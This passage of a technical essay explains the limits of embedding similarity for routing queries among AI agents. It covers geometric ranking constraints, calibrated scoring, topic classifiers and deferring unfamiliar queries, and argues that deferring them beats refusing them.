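An embedding can also fail for a geometric reason. Suppose embeddings have two dimensions and four agents have vectors pointing north, south, east and west. A query's cosine similarities to the north and south agents always add up to 0, and so do its similarities to the east and west agents. The north and south agents can therefore never be the two most similar, even if the query needs both.

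This limit doesn't affect small pools. If the vectors have at least as many dimensions as there are agents, and no agent's vector is a combination of the others, then every ranking of the agents has a query vector that produces it. 768 dimensions are more than enough for the firm's three agents or the 110 agents in the office assistant discussed earlier. The limit could matter in a marketplace with thousands of agents. It could also matter for a router that searches tens of thousands of stored queries, because some groups of those queries can never together be the nearest to a new query.

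If the embeddings of real queries vary in only 2 to 28 independent directions, as Li estimates, many of the rankings that the geometry allows may never occur. But extra dimensions would not solve the problem with the trust question. To solve it, the query's vector would have to reflect what the tax agent gets wrong about trusts, and an embedding model trained on similarity of meaning has no information about the tax agent.

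### What similarity shows instead

When a query is far from every tested example, the firm doesn't know whether its agents can answer it, but the distance isn't evidence that they can't. Zhou and colleagues removed agentic tasks whose prompts closely resembled the short tasks, yet at least one model solved 76% of the rest. A router that treated distance as inability would have refused all of those remaining tasks.

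Similarity to past failures is better evidence that no agent is able, but it is still weak. Suppose 20% of the firm's tax questions are beyond every agent. If a new question's nearest neighbour is one of these, the chance that the new one is too might rise to 30%. The router should lower its estimate of success, but if it refused all such questions, 70% of the refusals would be unnecessary.

The recorded failures may also be wrong. One task in CodeRouterBench asks for a function that finds the element that appears only once in a sorted list. This is a beginner's exercise, but Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5-Plus all scored 0. The prompt doesn't name the function, so the models had to choose a name, and the automatic test may have called a different one. A router would record the task as too hard for three capable models and might lower its estimates for similar tasks.

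A query's similarity to an agent's description shows only that the query is on the agent's subject, so a rule such as ADAPT's can reject the dog question but not the trust question.

### What similarity can still contribute

Similarity can help to provide an error guarantee, even though it can't prove inability. The calibrated procedure described earlier needs a score that ranks answers by how trustworthy they are, and past results can supply one. For example, the router could score each query by

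S(x) = the highest value of p̂(a, x′) − L · d(x, x′)

over all stored queries x′, where a is the agent chosen for x and p̂(a, x′) is its recorded success rate on x′. If the agent has a success rate of 0.9 on a stored query at a distance of 0.01, and L is 4, that query gives a score of 0.86. At a distance of 0.1, it gives only 0.5.

L is now just a setting the firm can choose using data kept separate from the calibration queries. If the firm chooses L badly, the score ranks answers less well and the router has to refuse more of them, but the bound on errors still holds as long as new queries resemble the graded ones.

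Embeddings can also sort queries into groups for separate calibration. Automatic clustering of the embeddings is unreliable. When Torti and colleagues tried it, the clusters matched the subjects fairly well on one test set but poorly on two others. A classifier trained on labelled examples worked better, identifying a query's topic with 92% to 94% accuracy. The firm could define groups such as "trusts" and "payroll" and train a classifier to recognise them. The bound would then apply to the queries the classifier puts in each group, including any it misclassifies.

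The cost is more grading. At 19 graded queries per group, the minimum for a 5% target, 20 groups need at least 380.

Finally, the router can abstain when no tested example is near. Li recommends being cautious or using a fallback when the distance to the k-th nearest neighbour is unusually large compared with the training data. Li also treats disagreement among the neighbours as a sign of uncertainty. A firm could, for example, set the cut-off at the distance that 95% of its familiar queries stay within, though about 5% of familiar queries would then also go to the fallback. The cut-off won't catch every unfamiliar query, because a new type of task can resemble an old one in topic or format.

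Deferring is usually better than refusing in these cases, because the router has no evidence that the query is too hard. On CodeRouterBench, sending every agentic task to Opus 4.6 solved four times as many tasks as routing each one by its neighbours. If the firm then tests its agents on a sample of the deferred queries, the next query of that kind will have a tested neighbour.
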